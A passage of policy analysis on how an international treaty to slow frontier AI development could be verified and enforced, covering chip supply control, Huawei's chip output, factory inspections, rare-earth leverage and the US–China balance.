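Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, but interest in slowing down grew during 2026. A statement called "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up. He argued that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Trump's opposition in Shenzhen to global rules suggests he still rejected calls for restraint.

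### Who could enforce it

Allied control of the chip supply would help verify and enforce such a treaty. Monitors could count new chips at the few factories that make nearly all the most advanced ones, and the allies could stop supplying a member that cheated. The harm from a cutoff would grow over time, because a country that could not replace its chips would fall further behind as better ones appeared.

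It would work best against countries that have no chip industry. It would be weaker against China, which would keep the chips it already has and is trying to avoid depending on foreign supplies. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s "as they try to build out their own chip stack", though he thought they were probably many years behind.

A country can be years behind in the chip market and still have enough chips to break a treaty. Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, according to the American estimate. If China kept a full year's output off the register, and the chips matched the H100, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ operations in about five months. Huawei's chips are slower, so the run would take longer, but it would still be a serious violation.

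Export controls can therefore make a treaty harder to verify, a drawback that comparisons of who is ahead leave out. An H100 that China buys openly has a known maker and a sales record, but the record of a chip that Huawei makes for a Chinese data centre may be visible only to Chinese officials. The controls did not start China's chip programmes, but they make self-reliance more urgent.

Chinese production could still be monitored. Advanced chip factories are large and few, and inspectors could watch their gates much as they watched missile factories under the 1987 treaty. China would have to agree to this, and it is unlikely to do so while other countries use the information to tighten their controls. A workable bargain might offer China chips or chipmaking equipment in exchange for monitoring both its imports and its own factories. The United States would have to accept the same inspections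 of its factories and data centres.

The treaty would also have to bind the United States, and allied control of chips would do little to enforce that. The allies depend on American designs, machines and military protection, so they would be unlikely to cut the United States off. China, however, could restrict exports of rare earths, minerals that many advanced industries need, as it did in 2025 in response to American tariffs. In principle, each side could answer a violation by cutting off something the other needs. That would be more balanced than a treaty enforced only by one side's allies, though both governments are trying to become less dependent on each other.

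Scher and colleagues would go further than trade penalties and let members sabotage or destroy a project that broke the rules, as a last resort. This threat might deter a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China would risk a nuclear war. The two leading members would therefore have to rely mostly on detecting violations early and on their own interest in preserving the agreement.

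The size of the American lead would affect China's willingness to sign. Because members could keep using their existing models, the treaty would preserve the leader's advantage. China might accept that if its models were only slightly behind. If Anthropic achieved the 12 to 24 month lead it wants, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to catch up before agreeing to stop.
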